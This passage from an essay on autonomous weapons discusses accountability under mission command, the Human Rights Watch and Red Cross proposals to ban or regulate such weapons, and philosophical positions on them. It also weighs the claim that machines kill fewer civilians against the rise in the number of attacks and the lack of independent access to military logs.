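A harder problem is that mission command depends on trust between people. A lieutenant who exceeds the commander's intent can explain the decision, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial. A machine can do none of these, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines as only partly able to meet several principles of mission command. If command is to replace control, the commander needs to take on the accountability that a human subordinate would have carried, and so needs to know the machine's limits at least as well as a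 lieutenant's. Otherwise, the commander becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Ban, regulate, or let the better shot fire

Some arguments for a ban do not depend on a responsibility gap. One is that machines cannot reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the laws of war require. This objection could weaken as the technology improves. Another is that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong however accurate it is. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people.

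Few campaigners want to ban all autonomous weapons. Before the Geneva conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A missile that attacks only incoming missiles at sea would probably remain legal under both proposals. The campaigners' main disagreement with governments such as the United States and Russia is about whether the rules should be legally binding.

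Philosophers have moved in a similar direction. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that existing criticisms leave room for the ethical use of autonomous weapons in limited roles against particular kinds of target, though he thinks their use against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects Sparrow's original argument from responsibility, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Restrictions on place, duration and type of target, the military equivalent of a drone's operating limits, suit this middle position because they make it easier for a commander to foresee what the weapon will do.

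The case for permitting the weapons is that they might kill fewer innocent people. A machine does not get frightened, tired or vengeful, and it can hold its fire even when that risks its own destruction. If that makes it more accurate than a soldier, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and it would be strange to justify those deaths to the victims' families by saying that somebody could be held responsible.

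This is a strong argument if the accuracy is real, but the number of attacks also matters. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks and a machine does so in 2. If the machine makes attacking so cheap and safe that an army launches three times as many attacks, wrongful attacks rise from 5 to 6. By the same 3/n formula used for drone tests, showing that the error rate is no higher than 2% would take about 150 attacks without a mistake, and someone trustworthy would have to identify the dead after each one. Enemies would also change their uniforms, vehicles and tactics, so one month's record might be a poor guide to the next.

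A delivery company can record its drones' errors in ordinary service, and a regulator can demand its logs. No outside body has comparable access to an army's logs. Until one does, the claim that a particular weapon errs less than soldiers comes from the people who want to use it. A government that relies on that claim should at least name the officer who will be held accountable if it proves false.
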